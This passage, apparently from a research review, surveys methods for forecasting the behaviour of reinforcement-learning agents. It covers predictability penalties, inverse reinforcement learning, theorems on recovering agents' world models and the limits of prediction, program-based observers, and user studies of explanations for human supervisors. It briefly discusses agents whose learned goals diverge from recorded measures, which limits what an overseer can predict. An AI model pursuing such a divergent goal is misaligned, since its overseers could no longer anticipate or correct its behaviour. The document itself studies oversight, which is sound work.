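The cars became more predictable by slowing down and no longer overtaking. Their reward per episode rose because their episodes lasted longer, but their average reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71, since the task rewards fast driving. At a roundabout, the penalty instead led the cars to drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and this got them out of it sooner. Driving this way makes a car easy to forecast but may not make other drivers any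 safer. One of the penalised agents at the roundabout had an entropy rate of −2.13 but received a reward of about 18 per episode, compared with about 29 for two of the other agents.

The method has other costs. The agent has to learn a model and an extra value function while it learns the task, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding high-entropy policies may prevent it from finding the best behaviour. The penalty $\sigma$ also ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. In the original maze, where both doors always work, it is zero even for an agent that tosses a coin at J. The same would be true of exact penalties in ordinary Sokoban, where each action has only one possible result. (The practical version uses the learned model's error, so it can also penalise states that are merely hard to predict.)

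You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, put the agent's actions into the penalty instead. They change the reward to

$$r^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \ln q(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the agent's encoding of the state and $q$ is a network that learns to guess each action from the previous action and the states before and after it. Regular movements, such as a steady gait, are easy to guess and therefore lose little reward. On six simulated locomotion tasks, You and colleagues report more regular actions, better performance and more resistance to noise than two earlier methods with similar aims. For walking robots, then, predictability may not cost any reward.

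However, the network $q$ receives the state that follows the action, which a forecaster doesn't have. An agent that tosses a coin at J can escape this penalty too, because its presence in room A reveals that it went left. The penalty measures how well someone could reconstruct the actions afterwards. A steady gait makes that easier and probably also helps with forecasting, but a low penalty doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

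Rewarding predictability directly can also stop an agent from doing its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes an agent that has to cross an open area, where an observer can't easily tell which way it will go next. The agent could get stuck repeating the action the observer considered most likely, even though the action didn't move it, because there was no penalty for doing so. Adding a small penalty for each step ensured that the agent reached its goal. The agent didn't need this penalty in a maze where the route was much less ambiguous.

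## Forecasting from behaviour alone

A forecaster often has neither the agent's plan nor a copy of its policy. For example, a cyclist beside a self-driving car, or an inspector reviewing an accident, may know only what the car did.

Counting may be enough in situations the record covers. Suppose the agent has passed J 100 times and gone left every time. If its chance of going right were 3% each time, it would have gone right at least once with probability 0.95, so the true chance is probably lower. This assumes the policy is fixed and doesn't depend on anything hidden, such as the lamp. Counting doesn't help in a state the agent has never visited, or after somebody moves a prize. In those cases the forecaster needs some idea of what the agent values and what it expects its actions to do.

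*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's goal, its policy and a model of the environment constrain each other. Someone who has two of them can try to work out the third.

| Known | Inferred | Name | Example at J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Policy | Planning | The map and the prizes imply that the agent goes left |
| Policy and model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning | The map and the left turn imply that box X holds the larger prize |
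| Policy and goal | Model | No standard name | An agent sent to box X goes left, so the left door probably leads there |

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour and a model of the environment to look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Usually, many reward functions would explain it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this remains true even with unlimited data.

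An observer who knows the map and sees a greedy agent go left at J learns only that the prize in box X is at least as large as the one in box Y. The prizes could be 10 and 8, or 100 and 1. Both boxes could also be empty, because every action would then tie.

The rewards can also sit in different places. *Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states that end the episode, and changes the reward to

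$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any route, the added terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every route from J therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best. In the maze, take $\Phi(A) = 10$, $\Phi(B) = 8$ and zero elsewhere:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| J to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
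| A to X | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| J to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| B to Y | 8 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

Under the shaped rewards, the agent receives all of its reward at the doors and none in the boxes. It behaves exactly as before, so no one can tell from recordings in this maze which rewards it learned from.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the forecast. Skalse and colleagues treat it as harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand, as they do for the original maze. If the exits are swapped, so that room A leads to box Y and room B to box X, a planner with the original rewards goes right. What a planner with the shaped rewards does depends on the rewards for stepping from A to Y and from B to X, which were impossible steps in the original maze. If the shaping formula covers those steps too, their rewards are −2 and 2, and this planner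 also goes right. But Skalse and colleagues note that changing the reward for an impossible step doesn't affect behaviour. An observer who sets both rewards to zero will predict left, by 9 to 7.2.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. Suppose the observer sees the agent go left when the left-hand route has two extra rooms and right when it has three. With a discount of 0.9, the prize in box X must then be between 1.23 and 1.37 times the prize in box Y. The true ratio is 1.25.

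### The assumed decision rule

To infer rewards from actions, the observer also has to assume how the agent turns rewards into actions. Suppose the agent goes left 86% of the time. A softmax rule with a temperature of 1 implies that left is worth 1.8 more than right. With a temperature of 5, the difference is about 9, which would mean a prize of 18 in box X if box Y holds 8. If the agent is ε-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.28$, the observer can infer that left is better but not by how much.

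An observer who infers an agent's values from its behaviour can even get their sign wrong. In a maze with prizes of −10 and −8, an agent that always takes the action with the lowest value goes left every time. That example is contrived, but the tree-search agent that ran only eight simulations is realistic. It always went right, although its value estimates were perfect. An observer who assumed that it searched thoroughly would conclude that box Y held the larger prize. If an operator then raised the budget to 800 simulations, the agent would go left 84% of the time, and the observer would be unable to explain the change.

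Decision rules with similar formulas can also produce different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues distinguish a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which applies a softmax to the optimal action values, from a *maximum causal entropy* agent, whose values include a bonus for keeping its later choices random. In the original maze the two behave identically, because the agent has no choices to make after J. If room A has a second exit to another prize of 10, then at a temperature of 1 the Boltzmann-rational agent still goes left with probability 0.86, while the maximum causal entropy agent does so with probability 0.92. An observer who assumed the second agent was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly attribute its extra left turns to a larger prize.

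### Inferring the model

The opening example of the maze with the unreliable door showed that the policy of an agent with one fixed goal does not include the probability of the door opening. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can infer such probabilities from the behaviour of an agent able to pursue many goals.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
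- The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as an input and acts deterministically.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its *failure rate*.

The observer extracts a probability by offering the agent bets. Suppose the left door opens with probability 0.8 and the agent can always get back to J. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action $a$ and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 25 pushes, or start with action $b$ and have it open more than $k$ times. The first action shows which option the agent is pursuing. At $k = 19$, "more than 19" has a chance of 0.62, so a perfect agent starts with $b$. At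 $k = 20$, "at most 20" has a chance of 0.58, so the agent switches to $a$. To estimate the door's probability, the observer subtracts a half from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 19.5/25 = 0.78.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing the worse option at $k = 19$ or $k = 20$ would reduce its chance of success by more than a quarter, and its failure rate allows a reduction of only a tenth.

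In general, the recovered probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105. For the door, the bound is 0.084, about four times the actual error of 0.02. An agent that fails far more often can have the same error bound if it handles longer goals. For example, a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 451 also gives a bound of about 0.105.

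The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound for an event with probability 0.01 is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can be this competent without having learned how often such an event happens. The method may therefore be of little use to a forecaster worried about a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot narrow down any single transition probability from the choices of an agent with only immediate goals. Each such goal is to be in one of certain states at the next step. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. The observer can never rule out this case, so any single transition probability could have any value from 0 to 1.

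The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with a simplified version of the procedure. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
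| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error much more than deeper goals did, and increasing the depth beyond 200 hardly helped. Presumably most of the remaining error comes from the agent itself. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

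The test was easy, though, because each agent learned an explicit model and answered every query by calculating from it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent known to have one. The theorem also covers model-free agents, but the experiment didn't include any.

The procedure also requires the observer to set the agent's goals, so a recording of its behaviour is not enough. Setting goals is impossible with an agent such as DQN that learned to maximise one fixed score. The procedure estimates the true environment, because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds in it. But someone forecasting the agent that wrongly believes the left door is locked needs to know that false belief. Richens and colleagues show that their result also holds if one assumes instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The procedure then recovers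 that model, including the false belief about the door.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), from the same group at Google DeepMind, asked in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how far recordings of an agent in one environment can be used to predict its behaviour in another. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can't see the model, but sees the circumstances of each decision, what followed, and the utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1.

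Their main assumption is *grounding*. In the environment where the observer watched it, the agent has the right probabilities for what follows each decision $d$:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

where $V$ stands for all the recorded variables and the hat marks the agent's beliefs. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions these come to the same thing.

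Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Their blood pressure falls in one of two ranges, also labelled 0 and 1. The new environment adds a second drug that puts every patient's blood pressure in range 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type as observed, and which work with the drug according to two possible internal models.

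| Patient type | Natural range | Works, as observed | Works with the drug, model A | Works with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| Success of treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

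Both models agree with every observation, but an AI with model A gives treatment 1 to patients on the drug, and an AI with model B gives them treatment 0. Treatment 1 always worked for patients who were naturally in range 1, but those patients are types 1 and 4. The drug also puts types 2, 3 and 5 in range 1, and no recording shows how they respond there, so the success of treatment 1 in the first group isn't enough to predict that the AI will give it to patients on the drug.

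A perfect transition model of the kind that Richens and colleagues recover wouldn't distinguish model A from model B, because both give identical probabilities for everything that happens without the drug. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Sometimes the observer can still rule a decision out. Suppose a change forces a variable $Z$ to the value $z$, and the agent acts in a context $c$. From the recordings, the observer works out three numbers for each decision $d$: the probability $m_d$ that $c$ and $z$ occur together, the average utility $y_d$ when they do, and the probability $u_d$ that $Z$ takes some value other than $z$. The first theorem by Bellot and colleagues holds that the agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$,

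$$\frac{y_d\,m_d}{m_d+u_d} \;-\; \frac{y_{d^*}\,m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}} \;>\; 0$$

The left-hand fraction is the worst case for $d$, where $d$ earns nothing wherever $z$ did not occur naturally. The other fraction is the best case for $d^*$, where $d^*$ earns the full 1 in those cases. If the worst case for $d$ is higher than the best case for $d^*$, the agent will not choose $d^*$, whichever model it has.

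The medical example has no extra context, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 1 worked for 40% of all patients while they were in range 1, and treatment 0 for 20%. The other 60% of patients were in range 0. The worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The worst case for treatment 0 minus the best case for treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither difference is positive, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

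Whether an observer can safely predict the agent's choice depends on how familiar the new situation is. If the success rates within range 1 stay the same but a share $q$ of patients are naturally in that range, the margin in favour of treatment 1 becomes $1.5q - 1$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds two-thirds. When $q$ is 90%, the margin is 0.35, and the observer can safely predict treatment 1.

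Recordings from several environments tighten these bounds, provided the agent is grounded in all of them. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will differ, but not how, no data could rule out any decision. Telling the agent how common each blood pressure range is in the new population helps somewhat. For a group of older patients with 90% in range 1, the two margins are at least −0.55 and −1, so neither treatment can be ruled out.

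### When the assumptions fail

An observer will rarely know whether an agent is grounded, whether it maximises utility exactly, or what its utility is. Bellot and colleagues relax each of these assumptions.

For grounding, they let the agent's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1 (the total variation distance). The medical margins then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by random sampling, which can miss the worst case.

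A harder problem is that grounding covers every decision, including those the agent rarely takes. In their study of MuZero, He and colleagues found that its models tended to be worst on those actions. The observer needs data on them too, but a greedy agent that always goes left at J provides no data about going right. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a period when the agent was still exploring.

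Inexact maximisation is easier to handle. If the agent reliably rejects a decision only when another looks better by more than $\lambda$, the observer replaces the zero on the right of the inequality with $\lambda$. With 90% of patients in range 1, the forecast of treatment 1 holds for any $\lambda$ below 0.35. This covers an agent that can't tell close options apart. To cover the eight-simulation agent at J, which always chose the door that was worse by 1.8, the observer would have to allow for an error that large.

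Unknown utility does the most damage. If the agent may be pursuing anything at all, the observer can't exclude any decision. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own measure of health, $Y^*$, and assume that whenever the recorded measure is good, $Y^*$ is good with probability at least $\alpha$. The margin for treatment 1 is then at least

$$\alpha\,P_1(Z=1, Y=1) - 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ this gives −0.64, and the margin for treatment 0 is at least −0.82. They take this as a sign that an observer could bound the agent's behaviour even when it has learned a slightly different goal. However, the expression can never exceed zero, no matter how common range 1 is or how close $\alpha$ is to 1, so it never excludes a treatment on its own. The assumption allows the AI to count every bad reading as good. If the observer also knew that the AI does so at most 10% of the time, and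 90% of patients were in range 1, the margin for treatment 1 would be at least 0.215, which is enough for a forecast.

Knowing which variables influence which others also narrows the range. Intervening on the environment, as revaluation tests such as LoCA do, can narrow it too.

### Observers that learn from other agents

All these results concern what an observer can prove. A learned observer settles for what is likely, given the other agents it has seen.

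In 2018, *Machine Theory of Mind* introduced ToMnet, the network mentioned earlier that learned to predict agents in grid mazes. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), one part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that represents its character, and another part combines those numbers with the current state to predict what the agent will do. In one test, ToMnet received between zero and ten isolated observation-action pairs from an agent's past, then predicted the agent's behaviour in a new maze. More pairs gave better predictions. With none, ToMnet still made sensible predictions, such as that the agent would move away from a corner or take the only object within reach.

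Training on many agents leaves a new agent's goal ambiguous, but lets ToMnet guess it from how common each goal was in training. If most agents in training valued boxes and few valued doors, ToMnet would predict that a new agent at J values boxes, and it would be wrong about an unusual agent that values doors.

ToMnet's designers deliberately left out the agent's internals. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes them as saying that such a model "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure", since people don't inspect each other's neurons. For an artificial agent, leaving out the internals can make predictions less accurate. In Chung and colleagues' Sokoban tests, the baseline predictor, an observer of this general type, did far worse than the version that also received MuZero's plan.

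A more recent method needs no training on other agents. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent an agent as a short computer program. Their system, ROTE, gives a language model the record of what the agent has seen and done, and asks it for about 30 Python programs that would behave the same way. It then weights each program $\lambda$ by

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

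where $p(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. Each program names one action per observation $o_i$. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1 - \epsilon$ and splits the rest among the others, so that one mistake doesn't eliminate a program. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each mistake makes a program 45 times less likely. The forecast is the weighted vote of the programs, run from the current state.

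Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three alternatives. The first was an imitation network similar to those in *Machine Theory of Mind*. The second, AutoToM, does inverse planning by having a language model propose goals and beliefs, then computing which best explain the actions. The third asks a language model for the next action. In a grid world with six actions, where either hand-written scripts or people controlled the agent, each method predicted the next ten steps from 20 observed steps. In a household simulator called Partnr, each method predicted which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly in its best setting.

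| Agent to predict | ROTE | Inverse planning | Asking a language model | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts in the grid world | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| People in the grid world | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than the imitation network in all three settings, even though in the grid world that network had trained on 900 recordings of the scripted agents. It predicted the people's next moves about as well as human observers did.

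The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence of how well inverse planning can work. AutoToM scored at or near chance on two of the tasks, and exactly zero on all three when it used either of two other language models. A score below chance suggests that these small models failed to produce usable answers. ROTE's default version scored 48%, 30% and 54%, so having more versions to choose from doesn't explain its lead.

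The programs can be reused in a different environment. In another test, ROTE took the programs it had built from observations of a scripted agent in one grid and used them, without any update, to predict the agent's moves in a different grid. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still better than the alternatives. Long forecasts also take much less computing time than with methods that query a language model at every step, because running a finished program requires little computation.

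None of these agents was trained by reinforcement learning, and many followed simple routines, such as patrolling a wall, that suit a short program. Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs into a fixed set of states and transitions lowered accuracy in Partnr, where the agents pursue goals without seeing everything, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such agents better. The programs "go left, then forward" and "find the shortest way to box X" would fit recordings from the original maze equally well, so ROTE would favour whichever one the language model was more likely to write. If somebody then swapped the exits, the two programs would predict that the agent goes through different doors.

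## What people can forecast when shown an agent's values

Most of the experiments so far used trained programs as forecasters. A person supervising an agent has seen far fewer examples of its behaviour than these programs and can't read its network's activations. Researchers therefore show people something simpler, such as the agent's action values, a picture of the inputs it responds to, or clips of what it does.

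When a person can see a greedy agent's values of 9 and 7.2 at J, forecasting its next action is trivial. It is harder to study an agent's values in some states and then forecast what it will do in others.

### Splitting a value by type of reward

An action value doesn't show what the agent expects to gain or lose. *Reward decomposition* splits the reward into types, such as points for damaging enemies and penalties for damaging friends, and the agent learns a separate value for each type. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, give the relation as

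$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the types. The agent still takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose box X in the maze holds a prize of 20 and a trap that subtracts 10, while box Y holds a prize of 9.5 and no trap.

| Action at J | Value from prizes | Value from traps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | 9 |
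| right | 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 | 0 | 8.55 |

The totals are enough to predict that a greedy agent goes left, but the parts become useful when something changes. If somebody halves both prizes, the value of going left falls to 9 − 9 = 0 and the value of going right to about 4.3, so the agent goes right once it has learned the new rewards. A person who has only the totals might expect them both to halve and predict that the agent will still go left.

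### Four groups and fourteen decisions

Anderson and colleagues tested whether such information helps people. They had 124 students watch an agent play a simple strategy game. None of the students had taken an AI course or were majoring in computer science. The agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

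The researchers divided the students into four groups. The first saw only the game and the agent's actions. The second also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that the agent's network responds to. The third saw *reward bars*, which split each action's value into six reward types, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

At each of 14 decisions, the students clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and explained why. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation of it given to their group. Because they forecast first, they could not simply pick the action with the highest bars, so the forecasts measure what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, the students described how the agent worked.

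Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher on their descriptions than students who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also had a significant effect when everyone who saw them was compared with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The two kinds of explanation also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Eight students noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friends, even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen reward bars.

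Those penalties came from training. The agent learned with SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, and that policy sometimes attacked friends at random. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two friends among the four objects, it would do so 5% of the time. The agent stopped exploring after training, but its values still included the penalties for those attacks. A forecaster who took the bars as predictions would expect damage that the trained agent almost never caused.

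### Better descriptions without better forecasts

The forecasts showed no such overall improvement, and no group got better during the session. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, describes how the results varied from decision to decision. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

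| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group with no explanation predicted correctly |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group with both explanations did worst, and the group with none did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |

Only decisions 3, 4 and 7 had an enemy tank on the map. Many students expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or threatened a friend, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of the six reward types was for tanks, so the labels on the bars may have revealed this to students.

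These patterns could be due to chance. Each group had about 31 people, so the difference between two groups on a single decision has a standard error of up to about 13 percentage points. If all four groups were equally good, each would come first on three or four of the 14 decisions on average. The saliency group came first on five, and the two groups with reward bars came first on a combined five. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether reward bars helped people predict actions.

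How the descriptions were scored may explain part of the mismatch. A student could earn half of the basic marks by writing that the agent acts consistently and tries to maximise its score, and another quarter by writing that it prefers to attack enemies. All three statements are true, but they don't help predict which of two enemy forts the agent will attack.

These students also had little data to learn from. They saw 14 decisions after a short tutorial, while Chung and colleagues' predictors had thousands of recorded transitions.

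### Too much to take in

The group that saw both explanations needed more extra time than the sum of the extra times for saliency maps alone and reward bars alone. Its members ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Among the students who saw explanations, those who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps.

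Decision 6 shows how this can lead to a wrong forecast. A student with no explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A student with both explanations chose the wrong object after trying to combine the agent's health, whether each object was a friend, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies.

Reward bars also drew attention away from the game. Many students who saw them tried to guess how the next bars would look and predicted the action from that. The group with only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the layout may have contributed, because the bars were some distance from the map on the screen.

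The experiment can't show that the combination itself caused the overload, because the group with both explanations also saw up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations as they need them, so that explanations don't complicate easy decisions. *Contrastive* explanations are one way to do this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Sreedharan and colleagues in which a person proposes a different sequence of actions, and the system replies that the sequence would fail, lead to an invalid state or cost more.

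Another approach is to have the agent choose what to show. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent that moves through tunnels predicts what an observer would infer from each possible saliency map. It mostly highlights its goal regions and obstacles, and leaves out areas that would make its model of the observer infer a different policy. These preliminary results are qualitative and cover what the agent selects, so they don't show that people would forecast its behavior better.

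### Saliency maps and causes

Saliency maps can also mislead people who have plenty of time to study them. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by changing one property of an object, such as its health, and measuring how much each part of the action value changed:

$$\Delta_u = |Q_c(s'_u, a) - Q_c(s,a)|$$

Here $s'_u$ is the state with object $u$ changed. The larger the difference, the brighter the object appears on the map.

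The formula discards the direction of the change. Suppose the agent at J can see the prize of 20 and the trap in box X. Changing the prize by 30% changes the value of going left by 5.4, and changing the trap by 30% changes it by 2.7. Both would be highlighted on a map of that value, although the prize attracts the agent and the trap deters it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found a more basic problem with saliency maps in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The maps did not reliably support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at "tunnels", or gaps in the bricks. A trained agent's map can be bright around a tunnel, but if this is because the agent aims at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall of bricks, first alone and then together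 with the ball and paddle, and neither time did the pattern around the tunnel carry over. The original map was therefore not good evidence for forecasting that the agent would aim at any tunnel.

Part of the difficulty is that most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce images the game would never display. The network's response to such an image may say little about how it responds to a real change in the game. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed how researchers use the maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game itself. (This is the same remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed for causal confusion.)

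*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduces a method that makes saliency maps more focused by balancing how specific and how relevant each highlighted feature is to the action. People in a chess study found these maps easier to interpret, but a hypothesis based on one still needs to be tested.

### Selected clips of behaviour

Someone who watches an agent at random may see a lot of uneventful corridor. A *behaviour summary* is a small set of clips chosen to be informative. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the states where the choice of action matters most to the agent, measured by

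$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the original maze, this would select J, with a score of 1.8, and skip rooms A and B, where the agent has only one option. A third door at J with a value of −100 would raise the score to 109, even though the values of left and right would be as close as before. A variant subtracts the second-highest value instead of the lowest, which makes the score equal to the action gap. *xSRL* (2024) selects the states with the highest estimated risk, which suits a forecaster worried about accidents.

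Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared selected clips with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. After screening, 127 participants remained for a highway-driving game and 159 for Ms. Pacman. Participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. They then ranked each agent's priorities, such as speed against staying in the right-hand lane.

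Reward bars improved participants' rankings in both games. HIGHLIGHTS videos led to better rankings than random videos in Ms. Pacman but not in the highway game, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars did not significantly improve rankings overall. The combination may have helped when the agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars on random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% for random videos. The confidence intervals for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

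Septon and colleagues chose reward bars because an earlier study that combined HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps had found little benefit from the maps. They note that people struggle to work out how a highlighted feature affects a decision, whereas a reward bar directly shows what the agent expects. They also acknowledge that their task may have favored reward bars. Ranking an agent's priorities takes little more than reading the bars, while forecasting its action in a new state requires another step, and the strategy-game students had trouble with that step.

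Summaries can also help people follow a team of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants each used a new kind of summary and a baseline that showed a separate flowchart for each agent. Their answers to questions about how the agents coordinated were more accurate with the new summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. Septon and colleagues likewise found that better performance did not bring higher confidence or satisfaction, so asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing their forecasts.

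### Predicting an AI agent and a human player

Even without explanations, people may have useful intuitions about how a task should go. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested this with a game where the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The 119 participants first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched between 50% and 75% of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. A reinforcement-learning agent flew half of the 40 landings and a human operator flew the other half, and the researchers matched the two for success rate.

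| What participants knew | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Not who was flying | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The figures are shares of correct guesses. People guessed less accurately about the AI's landings than about the human's in every comparison, whether or not they knew who was flying. Kandul and colleagues attribute this to a difference in flying style. The human usually steadied the ship above the pad and then descended, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground between them.

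Participants would have predicted the AI's landings slightly better by ignoring the recordings and answering "success" every time. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, that answer would have been right 60% of the time. When the figures in the table are weighted by the shares of successes and failures, participants were right about 58% or 59% of the time for the AI and 66% to 68% for the human. They could still tell the AI's successes from its failures to some extent.

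Participants also didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who landed more of their own ships were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident. Practice at a task may therefore give a supervisor false confidence about forecasting an agent that does it differently. The experiment covered one game and one trained agent, and participants predicted outcomes rather than actions. They received no feedback on their guesses, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have learned about the AI's style.

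### Explanations in words

More recent work has had some success with written explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation of its behaviour and predicted the action again. Explanations that a language model wrote using the paper's method led to significantly more correct predictions than no explanation or either of two simpler kinds. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones that human experts had written.

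Participants always predicted first without an explanation and then with one, so some of that improvement may come from seeing the problem a second time. A second look can't explain the advantage over the simpler explanations, because people also read those before a second attempt. The task was easier than the strategy game in one respect, because people read about the behaviour they were predicting before giving their final answer.

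*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes next-action prediction as a standard measure. It notes that this rules out explanations that name the next action, even where they would be useful to people, because they would make the test meaningless. It suggests also asking people to predict the next several actions, the action the agent considers worst, or its next sub-goal. A person might know that an agent is heading for box X without knowing its next move, and testing only the next move would miss that knowledge.

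## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

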